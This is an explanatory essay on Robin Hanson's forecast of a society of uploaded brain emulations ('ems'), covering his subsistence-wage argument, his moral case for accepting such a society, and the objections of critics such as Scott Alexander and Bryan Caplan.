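# Uploaded minds, competition and human values: should we accept a society of emulated workers?

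## The em society and the choice it poses

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a proposed technology for scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a computer model that behaves as the original brain would. Nobody can do this today. If it becomes possible, the result will be a mind in software with the memories, skills and temperament of the person scanned, and anyone who holds the file will be able to pause, speed up, store or copy it.

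In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tried to work out what society uploaded minds would form if they competed for work under light regulation. He predicted a few dense, hot cities where software people think about a thousand times faster than biological ones, earn little more than it costs to run them, and work most of the time. He thinks this world could well be a good one and asks readers to try seeing it as its residents would before they reject it, though many who try still recoil. The disagreement is worth having even for people who doubt that uploads are coming, because it concerns what makes a poor and busy life worth living and how far people may judge descendants who do not share their values.

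### How a brain could run on a computer

You can move a program from an old computer to a new one by studying it until you understand it and then rewriting it. Or you can write an emulator, a layer of software that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the program unchanged. In a talk on the book, Hanson proposed emulating the brain, which would not require a theory of how people think. It would require cheap parallel computers, a scanner that records which cells of which type connect to which others, and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

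An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. A true emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. This difference would matter to an employer because workers keep meeting situations that no record of their past behaviour covers.

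Hanson also assumes that emulations stay more or less black boxes. People could switch them on and off, copy them, erase them, run them fast or slow, and make a limited set of tweaks, but could not combine one person's ear for music with another person's memories. Emulations would therefore keep human psychology, so Hanson can apply ordinary economics and psychology to them. He sets aside whether they are conscious and whether a copy of you is you. That is reasonable for forecasting but not for ethics, because if emulations feel nothing, no life in those cities goes well or badly. The moral dispute over the scenario assumes that they do feel.

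### Life in the em society

Hanson calls an uploaded mind an "em". He expects early scanning to destroy the brain, so the first ems would be volunteers, and he expects them to be people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would favour the young, who learn better. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people found among billions. All the copies descended from one scanned person would form a clan. Clan members would share a single name, such as "John", trust each other more than families do now, and borrow, bargain and take legal responsibility as a unit. They would be unusual by today's standards, with ability and drive that Hanson likens to those of Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state.

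The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson's best guess is that the typical worker would run at a thousand times human speed, as a compromise. Much slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. Faster ems notice shorter delays, so they have to be closer together. At a thousand times human speed, two ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. In Hanson's scenario, the em economy doubles about once a month and the whole era lasts perhaps a year or two by the calendar. To a typical em, a month would feel like 83 years and the era like one or two thousand, so ems would find their world rather stable even though it would look frantic to humans.

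Copying also changes an em's working life. A spur is a copy that an em makes for a short task and that then ends or retires, usually within the working day. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to pay for their rest, but whatever they learn on the job is lost. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work. In his talk he described an em plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. After twenty years, the plumber who continued remembers a life of short shifts and long evenings, although plumbing took up more than 99 per cent of the time lived by all the copies.

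Hanson compares a spur to a party guest who has taken a drug at the start of the evening and will remember none of it. The guest could think "I am about to die" or "I won't remember this tomorrow". Hanson predicts that ems will take the second, more relaxed view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because it helps them get along in a world where spurs are everywhere. This forecast is plausible, since employers would be unlikely to keep copying people who panic at the end of each shift. It doesn't settle whether ending a spur harms anyone, and Hanson doesn't claim that it does.

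Most ems run on racks of hardware cooled by pipes, but live and work in virtual reality. The views there are splendid, every body is beautiful, and nobody has to feel hunger, pain, illness or grime, because such luxuries take little computing power to simulate. Ems mostly see an office, though, where they spend perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. After a subjective century or more (Hanson's figures vary), an em retires because its mind has grown too set in its ways to compete with younger ones. Retirement can be cheap, since an em that slows to 1 per cent of its working speed costs 1 per cent as much to run. But far more happens in the outside world during each subjective year of a slow retiree's life, and any of it might bring a war or a collapse, so the retiree survives only as long as the em civilisation stays stable.

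Biological humans can't earn wages in this world and, as Hanson puts it in the talk, have to retire all at once. They start out owning all the capital in an economy that doubles monthly, so as a group they get very rich very quickly. But many people own little besides their ability to work, and Hanson says that those without savings, insurance or some sharing arrangement would run out of money and starve. He recommends making such arrangements beforehand but does not promise that societies will. He expects ems to leave human owners alone, just as workers today don't rob pensioners, partly because the same institutions protect both groups. He limits that reassurance to the em era and says he doesn't know what comes after.

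### Why wages fall

Hanson set out the core economic argument more than twenty years before the book, in an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She might well agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living on what it could earn. The copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

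The numbers in this example are invented. Running one em lawyer costs $5,000 a year, including hardware, energy, cooling and space. At the start there are 1,000 lawyers, earning $100,000 each. Whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, the wage halves, because the extra lawyers have to take on less valuable work.

| Lawyers | Yearly wage | Yearly running cost | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|---|
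| 1,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| 16,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 64,000 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| 256,000 | $6,250 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| 400,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

At the start, a new copy earns $95,000 a year more than it costs to run. The copy and the lender split that surplus, so both gain. Each new copy also slightly lowers the wage of every other lawyer, but whoever makes the copy bears only a small part of that loss. So as long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, someone gains by making another, and copying stops only when the wage has fallen to that cost. Every deal was voluntary, and nobody wanted low wages, yet wages fell while total pay rose from $100 million to $2 billion. The size of that rise depends on the invented demand for lawyers, but Hanson expects the same pattern across the em economy, with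 total wealth rising as each worker's share shrinks.

So far the example has assumed that the originals are willing. Suppose one lawyer would not want a copy of herself to live on less than $60,000. If she were the only upload, copying would stop at about 2,800 lawyers. If a colleague would accept $20,000, the number rises to 25,000. If a third lawyer would accept $6,000, it rises to about 278,000, nearly all of them copies of that third lawyer. The wage falls to the lowest figure that any one capable person accepts, even if the average lawyer would refuse it. Hanson's argument depends on this step. In 1994 he granted that few productive people today would take a job at subsistence pay, but his argument needs only a few, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep their wages up.

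A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping the worker running, but the book's claim is a bit looser. Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. In the invented example, that means wages of up to $20,000. An em at the top of the range can spend three quarters of its pay on things other than staying running, while an em at the bottom has nothing to spare. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year for food and rent cannot live on either wage.

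The same happens in other trades, because copies will borrow money to train as plumbers if plumbers still earn well. Talent stops earning higher pay too, since the cleverest em is as easy to copy as any other. Wages therefore become more equal, though wealth may not. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than people do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

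The derivation assumes that copying is cheap, that some capable people are willing to be copied, that nothing effectively limits the number of ems, and that demand for human-like labour lasts. Numbers could be limited by a law that holds everywhere or by a pact among ems to keep themselves scarce. If a law capped the hypothetical lawyers at 4,000, they would go on earning $50,000 each. Hanson agrees with the general point. Asked about it after his talk, he said that under very strong population control a small number of ems could all be rich. Demand matters because if some other machine did the lawyer's work for $500 a year, nobody would pay $5,000 to run an em.

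Hanson had made most of the argument by 1994. He had already described the loans, the falling wages, the tiny fast bodies and the quick selection of people who value life even when it is hard, and had advised politicians to tax copies rather than ban them if they had to act. The book broadened the argument by applying what he took to be the standard results in each field, from physics through economics to sociology, and combining them into one consistent picture that extends to em cities, courts, marriages and religion.

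### How likely, and how soon

A picture this detailed is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, and Hanson agrees. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an early roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, quotes him on this in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson puts the chance of events unfolding exactly as he describes at "much less than one in a thousand". But he expects his analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 per cent of the futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent of futures overall. If the analysis is useful only where the assumptions hold, he gave them about a one in three chance. These estimates are rough, since nobody could say afterwards whether a future had been "usefully informed".

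One of those assumptions is that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability, which leaves an era in which em labour is worth buying. In the talk, Hanson supported this with an informal poll of AI researchers who had spent at least twenty years in the field. He asked how far the field had come in that time, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

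Brain emulation is much further along in worms and flies than in people. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete wiring maps exist only for small animals, such as a roundworm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly with about 140,000. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. After enthusiasts connected a newly released fly wiring map to video games in September 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the first human brain on a computer is likely within a few decades, but not within a few years. That is probably too late for Hanson's ordering,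 in which emulations come before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo whose author drafted it with an AI model, also concludes that this ordering is unlikely. The author expects artificial general intelligence probably within five to ten years, but the memo's technical reasons do not depend on that date. The most advanced simulation of a whole worm cannot learn, and an emulation that cannot form memories would be of little use as a worker. A single early human emulation might also need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, which would make it too expensive to undercut anyone.

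The assumption that ems would arrive before AI now looks wrong, which makes the scenario an unlikely forecast of the next era. It is still possible, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats emulation as a separate route with different bottlenecks, so a stall in deep learning, the method behind current AI, would not necessarily delay it. The wage argument also applies to AI. Sandberg points out that once anybody can turn capital almost directly into labour, the economy probably grows explosively whether the labour comes from ems or from AI. But AI workers would not have the human psychology of ems, and the moral question is sharpest when it concerns enormous numbers of people much like us living on very little. The scenario only has to be possible to raise that question.

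### Three questions and three positions

Readers of Hanson tend to confuse three questions: what would happen, whether it would be good, and whether anyone could choose otherwise. He wrote mostly about what would happen if people did the least to avoid it. Economists and neuroscientists can check that forecast, but it could be right in every detail and the resulting world still be dreadful. It could also be wrong about wages and still describe lives that would have been fine. Whether the scenario is likely and whether it is acceptable therefore need separate arguments.

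Whether anyone could reject such a society is a political question. Hanson told his audience, "If you don't like it, change it," but said this would take something close to a world government that checks everybody's computers for unapproved ems. He called that possible but dangerous, and he doubts that governments will be capable of it in time. A country could take less drastic measures, such as taxing copies or spreading the ownership of capital before human wages collapse, without deciding how many ems the world may contain. Neither measure would stop em wages from falling, so anyone who objects to the em lives themselves would still need global enforcement.

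People who would accept the em society think that most ems would have lives worth living and that humans could prosper beside them, so we should let it come and try to ease the transition. People who would refuse it think that a world reduced to productive work is not worth having, no matter how many workers it has or how content they are, and that we should prevent it if we can. People who would restrain it see no great wrong in uploading itself, but want some authority to limit copying or otherwise curb competition so that ems keep enough pay and free time for a life outside work.

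## The case for accepting an em society

Hanson presents himself as an expert on facts, not values, and says that his personal values have no bearing on the quality of his book. When people press him, though, he defends the em society, and his book, blog posts and replies to critics add up to a moral case for accepting it. As a list of premises, it looks roughly like this:

1. Ems would be human in mind. They would think and feel much as we do, so their lives would matter as ours do.
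2. Most ems would find their lives worth living.
3. There would be many billions of ems, and perhaps trillions.
4. Ems would come on top of the people who exist anyway, and would not make those people's lives worse.
5. Earlier changes of era looked repugnant to people raised before them, yet later generations accepted them. Our revulsion at the em era is therefore poor evidence against it.

If these premises are right, a world is better with an em society than without one. The premises about minds, lives and numbers support this conclusion, and the premise about earlier eras is for readers who accept the others but are still horrified by the idea.

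The case also requires the moral assumption that adding people whose lives are worth living makes a world better. A life is worth living, in this sense, if it is better for the person who lives it than no life at all. Philosophers who hold the total view go further and say that one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. Suppose that 10 billion humans have 50 units of welfare each and a trillion ems have 1 unit each. The humans have 500 billion units in total and the ems add 1,000 billion, so the total triples, although every em is far worse off than every human. If each em's welfare were minus 1, the ems would reduce the total to minus 500 billion. With so many ems, the total view's verdict depends almost entirely on whether the typical em's life is slightly good or slightly bad.

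### Why ems might be glad to exist

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes ems who remember a past, look forward to a future, get tired, feel ashamed, and have friends, lovers and bosses. Employers would favour unusual people, but nearly all ems would still fall near the human range. The common worry that machine successors would care about nothing we recognise hardly applies to ems, as long as they feel anything at all.

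Hanson thinks most ems would like their lives. Whoever makes an em usually has a job in mind, and the em remembers agreeing to that job before the copying, so Hanson expects ems to feel more grateful to exist than we do. Most would love their work because competition favours people who do. They would remember a lot of recent leisure and a long history of succeeding against the odds. They could look at older copies of themselves to see how a career or a marriage was likely to turn out.

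Hanson adds that productive people are happier, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that ems would be happy. Productive people today may be happier largely because they usually earn more than their neighbours and have higher standing. A productive em would have neither advantage, because it would live among equally productive ems on the same low wage.

Low pay is an obvious reason to doubt that we should accept an em society. In January 2015, a commenter argued in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a book on advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that being poor is nothing like being a slave. The commenter, presumably Hanson since another participant called him Robin, added that most people who ever lived were poor, and that ems would at least have comfortable bodies and beautiful surroundings. Someone objected that nice surroundings can give only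 limited pleasure, and that ems who cared about them too much would lose out to ems who cared only about the job. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. This addresses the concern about distraction, but not how much beautiful surroundings would improve a life spent working.

Ems might still end up as somebody's property. When a listener raised this after his talk, Hanson said that owning workers brings little profit if free workers cost about the same to keep. He added that the first ems would be volunteers and that people who expected to be enslaved would not volunteer, though he admitted that those who did could be mistaken about how they would be treated.

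According to Hanson, almost all humans lived near subsistence level until about 200 years ago, and a billion still do. Anyone who thinks that no life at subsistence is worth living must also think that most of their ancestors' lives were not worth living. Hanson grants that it is good to be rich, but he thinks people exaggerate when they describe the lives of foragers and farmers as hell.

The number of ems matters so much to his case because he counts people who might never exist. When a member of the reading group promised universal abundance, the commenter addressed as Robin answered that this would require strong limits on population, and so would mean abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't exist yet. On this view, a law that prevents a trillion decent lives does something terrible to a trillion people. A critic can reply that a copy nobody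 makes isn't poor, because it doesn't exist. The case can still hold, since a world with more good lives might be better even if nobody in the smaller world is deprived of anything. But a reader who thinks that only existing people matter has no reason to want the extra trillion lives.

The premise that existing people would not lose out is less certain. It depends on whether human societies provide in time for people who live on their wages and own nothing.

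### Three eras and what people valued in them

Hanson divides the human past into three eras. People foraged until about 10,000 years ago, farmed until a few hundred years ago, and have lived by industry since then. He argues that each change of era altered what people thought was right, and he expects the em era to do so again. His comparison looks like this in outline:

| | Foragers | Farmers | Industrial people | Ems (forecast) |
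|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Norms against bragging and open dominance | Distinct classes, slavery | Fewer open classes, strict ranking at work | Classes based on speed, less democracy |
| Work | More leisure, more music and art | Harder and more tedious | More leisure than farmers | At least half of waking hours |
| Property | Norms against hoarding big game | Ownership of land, wives and slaves | High individual wealth and spending | Less value placed on sharing |
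| Religion | Little pressure from moralising gods | Strong religions and pressure to conform | Self-direction, less religion | More religion and ritual |
| Sex | More relaxed | Stricter before and outside marriage | More relaxed again | Still relaxed |

Hanson attributes most of this pattern to wealth. Humans evolved as foragers, so forager habits feel natural to us. Farming required behaviour that felt wrong, which farming societies enforced through religion, conformity and the fear of ruin. As industry made people richer, those pressures weakened and attitudes drifted back towards those of foragers. The exception is work, where employees today accept more detailed orders and more frequent public ranking than most farmers would have tolerated, because refusing would threaten their incomes. Ems would be poor again, so Hanson expects them to return to farmer attitudes in most things, and their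 views on work, rank and religion might be closer to a medieval peasant's than ours are.

Hanson argued in 2008, and again in a later blog post, *Ems Like Alters?*, that each new way of life also spread at the expense of the old one. Hunters could not see how a farming life would work, and farmers could not see how an industrial one would. Both found the new life "immoral and repugnant" and resisted it through their laws and customs. But the few groups that adopted it won so decisively that the others eventually converted or were pushed aside. Farmers, for instance, lived more densely than foragers, which helped them in war.

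The groups that lost out in earlier transitions did not always disappear. Many foragers took up farming and had children with the farmers who moved in. The gains from industry spread from England to nearby Europe and, to a lesser extent, to the rest of the world. Hanson thinks the move to an em economy would break this trend towards wider sharing. Most humans would probably gain materially, but copies of a tiny fraction of them would dominate the new society.

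The history of the three eras suggests that moral objections alone won't stop a way of life that makes its adopters much more powerful. It is weaker evidence about whether the new way of life is good. In the same post, Hanson writes that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted genocide, mass slavery and the starvation of the poor, and that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well". He uses this to predict that ems will take a relaxed attitude to ending copies. But if people can get used to slavery, their getting used to something can't show that it was right. The book also claims that new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations. This should make us less sure of our own values, but it gives us no reason to trust those of the ems. At most, the history is a reason to hesitate before condemning them.

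### Before disowning a descendant

In *On Disowning Descendants*, his best-known appeal to readers who dislike the em society, Hanson asks only that they hesitate before rejecting it. Parents sometimes disown a child for betraying their most important values. He thinks this can make sense if the parents really do have values that a child could betray so deeply, but they should study the child carefully first. If a son refuses to fight in his country's war, or a daughter goes to work for a cigarette manufacturer, the parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is truly one of their core values. It might be an opinion they adopted long ago because it seemed to serve some deeper value, in which case they could revise it.

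Hanson then compares his readers to those parents. Our descendants in the next era may live as differently from us as we do from farmers, or as farmers did from foragers. Foragers who lived beside farmers often criticised farmer culture harshly, and farmers later did the same to industrial culture. Many must have wanted to disown any descendants who took up the new ways. If they had asked us, we would have told them to look closely at those descendants' lives and opinions before deciding. Hanson likewise advises his readers to try to see the em era as a typical resident would, find out what ems enjoy and take pride in, and listen to their criticisms of us.

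Hanson does not claim that everyone who studies the details of an em society will accept it. A reader might still prefer to prolong the industrial era, even if the next era would hold far more creatures who consider their lives worth living and would be much better at preventing extinction. He accepts that such a reader may be staying true to core values. He tells those who still want to disown their em descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

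How much learning about em life can change a reader's mind depends on the reason for the objection. A reader who objects to the long working day because it leaves no time for friends may soften on learning that Hanson expects ems to work in teams that socialise and retire together. But more facts about em offices will not sway a reader who thinks that nobody should have to earn the right to go on existing, because he already understands that ems would have to.

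The analogy is also imperfect because a disowned child goes on living, while ems whom we reject in advance will never exist. Deciding whether to have a child would be a closer comparison, and we usually let prospective parents make that decision by their own values. Hanson could answer that humanity will probably have these descendants whatever his readers feel about them, so his readers can only decide how to regard them. But then the analogy rests on his claim that we have little choice, which needs its own defence.

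### How Hanson scores the em world

In *Choices*, the chapter of the book that evaluates the scenario, Hanson says the verdict depends on the criteria. People who don't care about the distant future will rate the em era zero however it turns out, and people who care mainly about the very distant future will judge it by what it leads to. For everyone else, he starts with the standards most people seem to use. He cites a 2013 study by Bain and colleagues that asked people to evaluate possible futures for 2050. Respondents cared most about how honest, caring and friendly people would be. They cared little about future wealth, freedom, disease or pleasure, and only somewhat more about equality and meaning in life.

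Hanson thinks the em world does well on warmth and morality. He expects ems to be more honest, agreeable, cooperative and law-abiding than we are. He also thinks the em world does well by the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

But his own explanation of the survey weakens the appeal to warmth. He suggests that people think about the far future abstractly and that abstract thinking serves partly to make a good impression. By praising future kindness, we show respect for kindness. If that is why people give these answers, the survey records what sounds good to say, and it is not a very demanding test for an em world to pass. The utilitarian count matters more to his case than the appeal to warmth.

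In his talk, Hanson gave a longer list of good and bad features without saying how much each should count. Among the good ones, a larger economy could spend more on art and music, since a song costs the same to make however many people hear it, and ems would live in bigger cities with more going on. The bad ones were subsistence wages, many short-lived copies, greater inequality, larger and more bureaucratic firms, and less nature and democracy. He thought someone from a thousand years ago would love or hate our world depending on the first few things they heard about it.

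Hanson was more definite when Bryan Caplan asked him on Econlib (2016) to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the question to be about the value of the whole future. He gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans died out a year after that, the score would be 4.9.

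On Hanson's scale, reaching the em stage adds thirty times as much value as the extinction of biological humans would remove. Caplan was appalled, and replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson answered that a drop of 0.1 is "a HUGE harm" if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also accused Caplan of caring about which atoms a mind is made of.

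Hanson is right about the arithmetic, since a small share of an enormous total can be larger than everything humans have valued so far. But his ranking still means that he would prefer ems plus human extinction to humans alone. For him, the case does not really depend on the premise that ems are added to the existing human population, though that premise makes the case easier for others to accept. His 5 also includes the chance of whatever follows the em era, so it is not a rating of em lives alone.

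### Whether anyone gets to choose

In an online discussion, a commenter asked Hanson whether people should work to avoid his upload future or to bring it about. He replied that it depends on the alternative. When the commenter asked him to compare it with life now, he said that this "isn't a realistic choice", but that without ems there would be billions of humans. If ems arrived as he envisions, there would also be trillions of ems with lives worth living, and the humans would live about as well as they would have anyway. "That sounds good to me," he wrote. His answer covers most of the positive case, including the assumption that more good lives make a better world.

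He called the choice unrealistic because he thinks people overestimate their influence over such large and distant matters. In his view, nobody can choose between uploads, other kinds of AI and neither, though people might bring about an upload world a little sooner or make the transition a little more stable.

The book supports this by arguing that anything short of strict global control over reproduction would favour whoever evades it. Suppose 1,000 ems obey a ban on copying and one does not. If the evader and its copies double every month, after ten months there will be 1,024 of them, more than the ems who obeyed. The example assumes that nobody catches them, so it shows how effective enforcement would have to be, but not whether anyone could achieve it.

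Hanson thinks the transition is worth influencing. If cell models are the last necessary technology to be ready, he expects ems to arrive without warning and a narrow group to get ahead. If computers come last, people can see ems coming, and many can take part from the start. He therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models. He also wants humans and ems to share institutions and advises people to hold assets that don't depend on their wages.

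An em society could be unavoidable and still be bad. If Hanson is right about how little influence people have, they would be wise to prepare for ems rather than try to prevent them, whatever they think of the resulting world.

### Cultural drift and the case today

Hanson's view of our own era has darkened since the book. In 2016 he already called it a "dreamtime", a brief period in which wealth lets people behave in ways that evolution would normally weed out, with low fertility in rich countries as his clearest example. He wrote about this fairly calmly, as something that would end. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a longtime reader, says that his tone changed a few years ago and quotes him saying that he can no longer stay loyal to his culture. This comes close to disowning his contemporaries, although he once asked readers to study their descendants before disowning them.

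Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean that a society's norms change without enough pressure to remove changes that make it less likely to last. *Staying Like Foragers* (May 2026), which gives a full version of the argument, argues that wealth and peace let people return to forager attitudes. Elites around the world now talk to each other as if they belonged to one forager band, and governments follow whatever they agree on. Youth movements change core values quickly, with little regard for whether the new values help a society survive. The forager habit of watching for anyone who might gain dangerous power also leads elites to over-regulate new technology. Hanson concludes that our civilisation will probably fall and that the descendants of groups like the Amish, who have many children and keep apart from the rest of society, will build its replacements.

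To test whether values have moved back towards forager ones, he asked three AI language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify them. Of the changes that fitted either type, 89 per cent in the last century were towards forager ways, compared with 59 and 65 per cent in the two centuries before that and 37 per cent from 1400 to 1726. This fits his account of a recent return to forager values. But the same models chose and classified the changes, and the exercise cannot show that wealth caused the shift or that the shift endangers anyone.

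If the theory is right, our dislike of the em society carries less authority as an objection to Hanson's case, because it comes from values that have been changing fast and may not last. Hanson has used the same point to argue against restraint, saying that a world government set up to protect our shared values from competition would be protecting something that isn't stable.

But he has also moved closer to his critics. In the May post he writes that forager-style culture created the intellectual world he has loved all his life, in which smart young people talk idealistically about big problems and then influence policy. He wants to save a lot of it. He suggests judging policies with tools such as decision markets, in which speculators bet on what a policy would achieve, and giving survival a much larger place among our deepest values. In autumn, Hanson (2026) warned that civilisations may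 keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt that don't involve mass death. He still accepts that competition will shape the future, but like many opponents of the em society, he now wants to preserve particular things he loves.

The May post does not mention ems, but its argument bears on them. Em clans and cities that compete as hard as Hanson expects would quickly drop customs that weakened them, so an em civilisation might avoid the decline he fears for ours. People who worry about collapse would then have a further reason to accept an em society. But avoiding decline would not show that the civilisation deserved to last, and Hanson himself wrote in 2016 that adaptive behaviour can leave life as a whole worse off.

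## The case for refusing it

Even if an em society were rich, orderly and full of people who are glad to exist, you could still think it bad to create one. Some people object that the lives would hold too little besides work, or that ems would have almost no say in living that way. Others object to ending copies in enormous numbers, or fear that ems would be slaves. The bleakest objection is that ems might keep a human form after losing whatever makes a human life matter. Answering one of these objections rarely answers the others. For instance, proof that ems would be free workers would not show that their lives held enough besides work.

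Some of the critics whose arguments support refusal do not themselves conclude that we should refuse. The blogger Scott Alexander finds the em world dystopian, but he liked Hanson's book and recommends it. Caplan expects ems to be slaves but hopes they arrive, because he thinks they would feel nothing.

### Work, leisure and family

In his 2016 *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepts most of what Hanson says about the comforts of emulated workers, and grants that those without leisure would mostly be copies of people who don't miss it. But he points out that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* also has low crime, ample food and full employment. Although its citizens are content, readers find that world horrifying because they want more for people than security and contentment.

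Ems risk losing free time, love and family. They have no biological bodies and can't have children in the ordinary way. Hanson himself thinks that changes to em minds might greatly reduce the desire for sex and romance without hurting productivity, and that many of the most productive ems might accept such changes.

Alexander admits that a utilitarian will find it hard to object if everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day. He agrees that our ancestors would look at our era with horror, but he does not conclude that we should approve of whatever comes next. He calls his own values "provincial and arbitrary" and would still sacrifice almost anything to defend them.

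Alexander is irritated by people who approve in advance of anything their descendants might value, because they usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story set in an ordinary future of starships and aliens, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for speculating about it. Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that might upset people who claim to be relaxed about changing values.

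This kind of refusal would not persuade an em, and Alexander doesn't claim it would. And if he may defend his values just because they are his, a medieval farmer could have fought against our world on the same grounds.

### An economy with nobody in it

To explain what else might be lost, Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families and the chief executive wants a yacht. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something besides profit.

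Now the company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses better. Each change makes the company more profitable. Then banks that lend only to increase their own value replace the shareholders who wanted yachts, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other factories. If this happened everywhere, algorithms would lend to algorithms that make goods for other algorithms. The economy could build mines, roads and even spaceships, but nobody would be there to benefit. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and takes the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who seems to welcome it.

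He imagines a range from today's human world to this empty economy. Ems who get leisure lie somewhere in between, and ems who get none lie closer to the empty economy. He puts ems on the range because the ems who replace people in Hanson's economy have lost some of their humanity, including their bodies and ordinary parenthood, and because Hanson doesn't seem sure they would keep their leisure. He also expects competition to alter ems until almost nothing human remains, but that forecast needs its own defence.

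A comment by Hanson seems to support the comparison. Replying to a reader under one of Caplan's posts on Econlib, he wrote that most of what a subsistence economy produces is the minimum its members need. For ems, that means computers, energy, cooling and the like, so they would work mainly to make the hardware that runs them.

A circular economy can still have a point if the lives inside it are good for the people who live them. Medieval farmers mostly grew food to feed farmers, and we don't usually call their lives pointless. Alexander's objection is therefore strong against ems who can no longer think of anything but the task, and much weaker against ems who have friends, jokes and a favourite view from the office.

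He also thinks the far end of the range could be morally neutral, if the economy there has no conscious thought in it or its workers are permanently content. Ordinary humans might meanwhile live well in enclaves on investment income. If so, the worst part of the range may be just before the far end, where workers can still suffer but have lost most of what made up for the suffering.

### Do we admire people who only work?

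Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks Alexander values leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human or morally important. Hanson finds this ironic, because Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. He thinks many copies of Alexander, pretty much as he is, would be in demand in an em economy. Hanson says most of the people we respect and celebrate are workaholics, so we should be able to find value in ems who live like them.

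He also doubts that employers would gain by stripping minds down. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A mind that wanders may find a problem or an opportunity that nobody was looking for. People who think only about the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people build them.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that long hours alone make a life worthless, but a weaker one to Alexander, whose main concern was workers who can never think about anything but work. It also protects love and rest only as far as they raise output. If a worker does best with twenty minutes of rest, the employer has a reason to allow twenty minutes but not a free evening. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

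Our admiration for busy people also depends on their circumstances. Most of us admire a violinist who practises ten hours a day because she loves it. If her landlord would evict her for dropping to nine, she might play just as well and love it just as much, but we would think something had gone wrong and blame the landlord. An em is closer to the violinist facing eviction, because it can't pay for its hardware if it falls behind its competitors.

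Hanson could point out that the em remembers agreeing to the job and can retire by slowing down. Both points have some force, but the person who agreed did so before being copied, and could often keep the old life while the copy took the new one. Slow retirement is also precarious. And people change, so an em who loves contract law at 30 may be sick of it at 70 and still have decades to go before it retires.

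Employers might find people who would choose such a life even if they had other options, and those people would lose less by having no alternative. But their consent would tell us little about what people in general would choose. Alexander worries that an em economy could ignore the moral horror of 99 per cent of people by copying the 1 per cent who don't mind. If 99 out of 100 people turn down a job with no free time, and the employer makes a million copies of the one who accepts, a poll of the workforce will find nobody who objects.

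### Wanting to live and being happy

Hanson emphasises that ems would want to exist, since people who value life even when it is hard would agree to more copying. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong objected that uploads could love life and still be unhappy. His post was about Malthusian copying, which continues until workers earn only enough to keep running. This copying selects for a strong wish to go on living, but it selects for happiness only if unhappy ems work less well.

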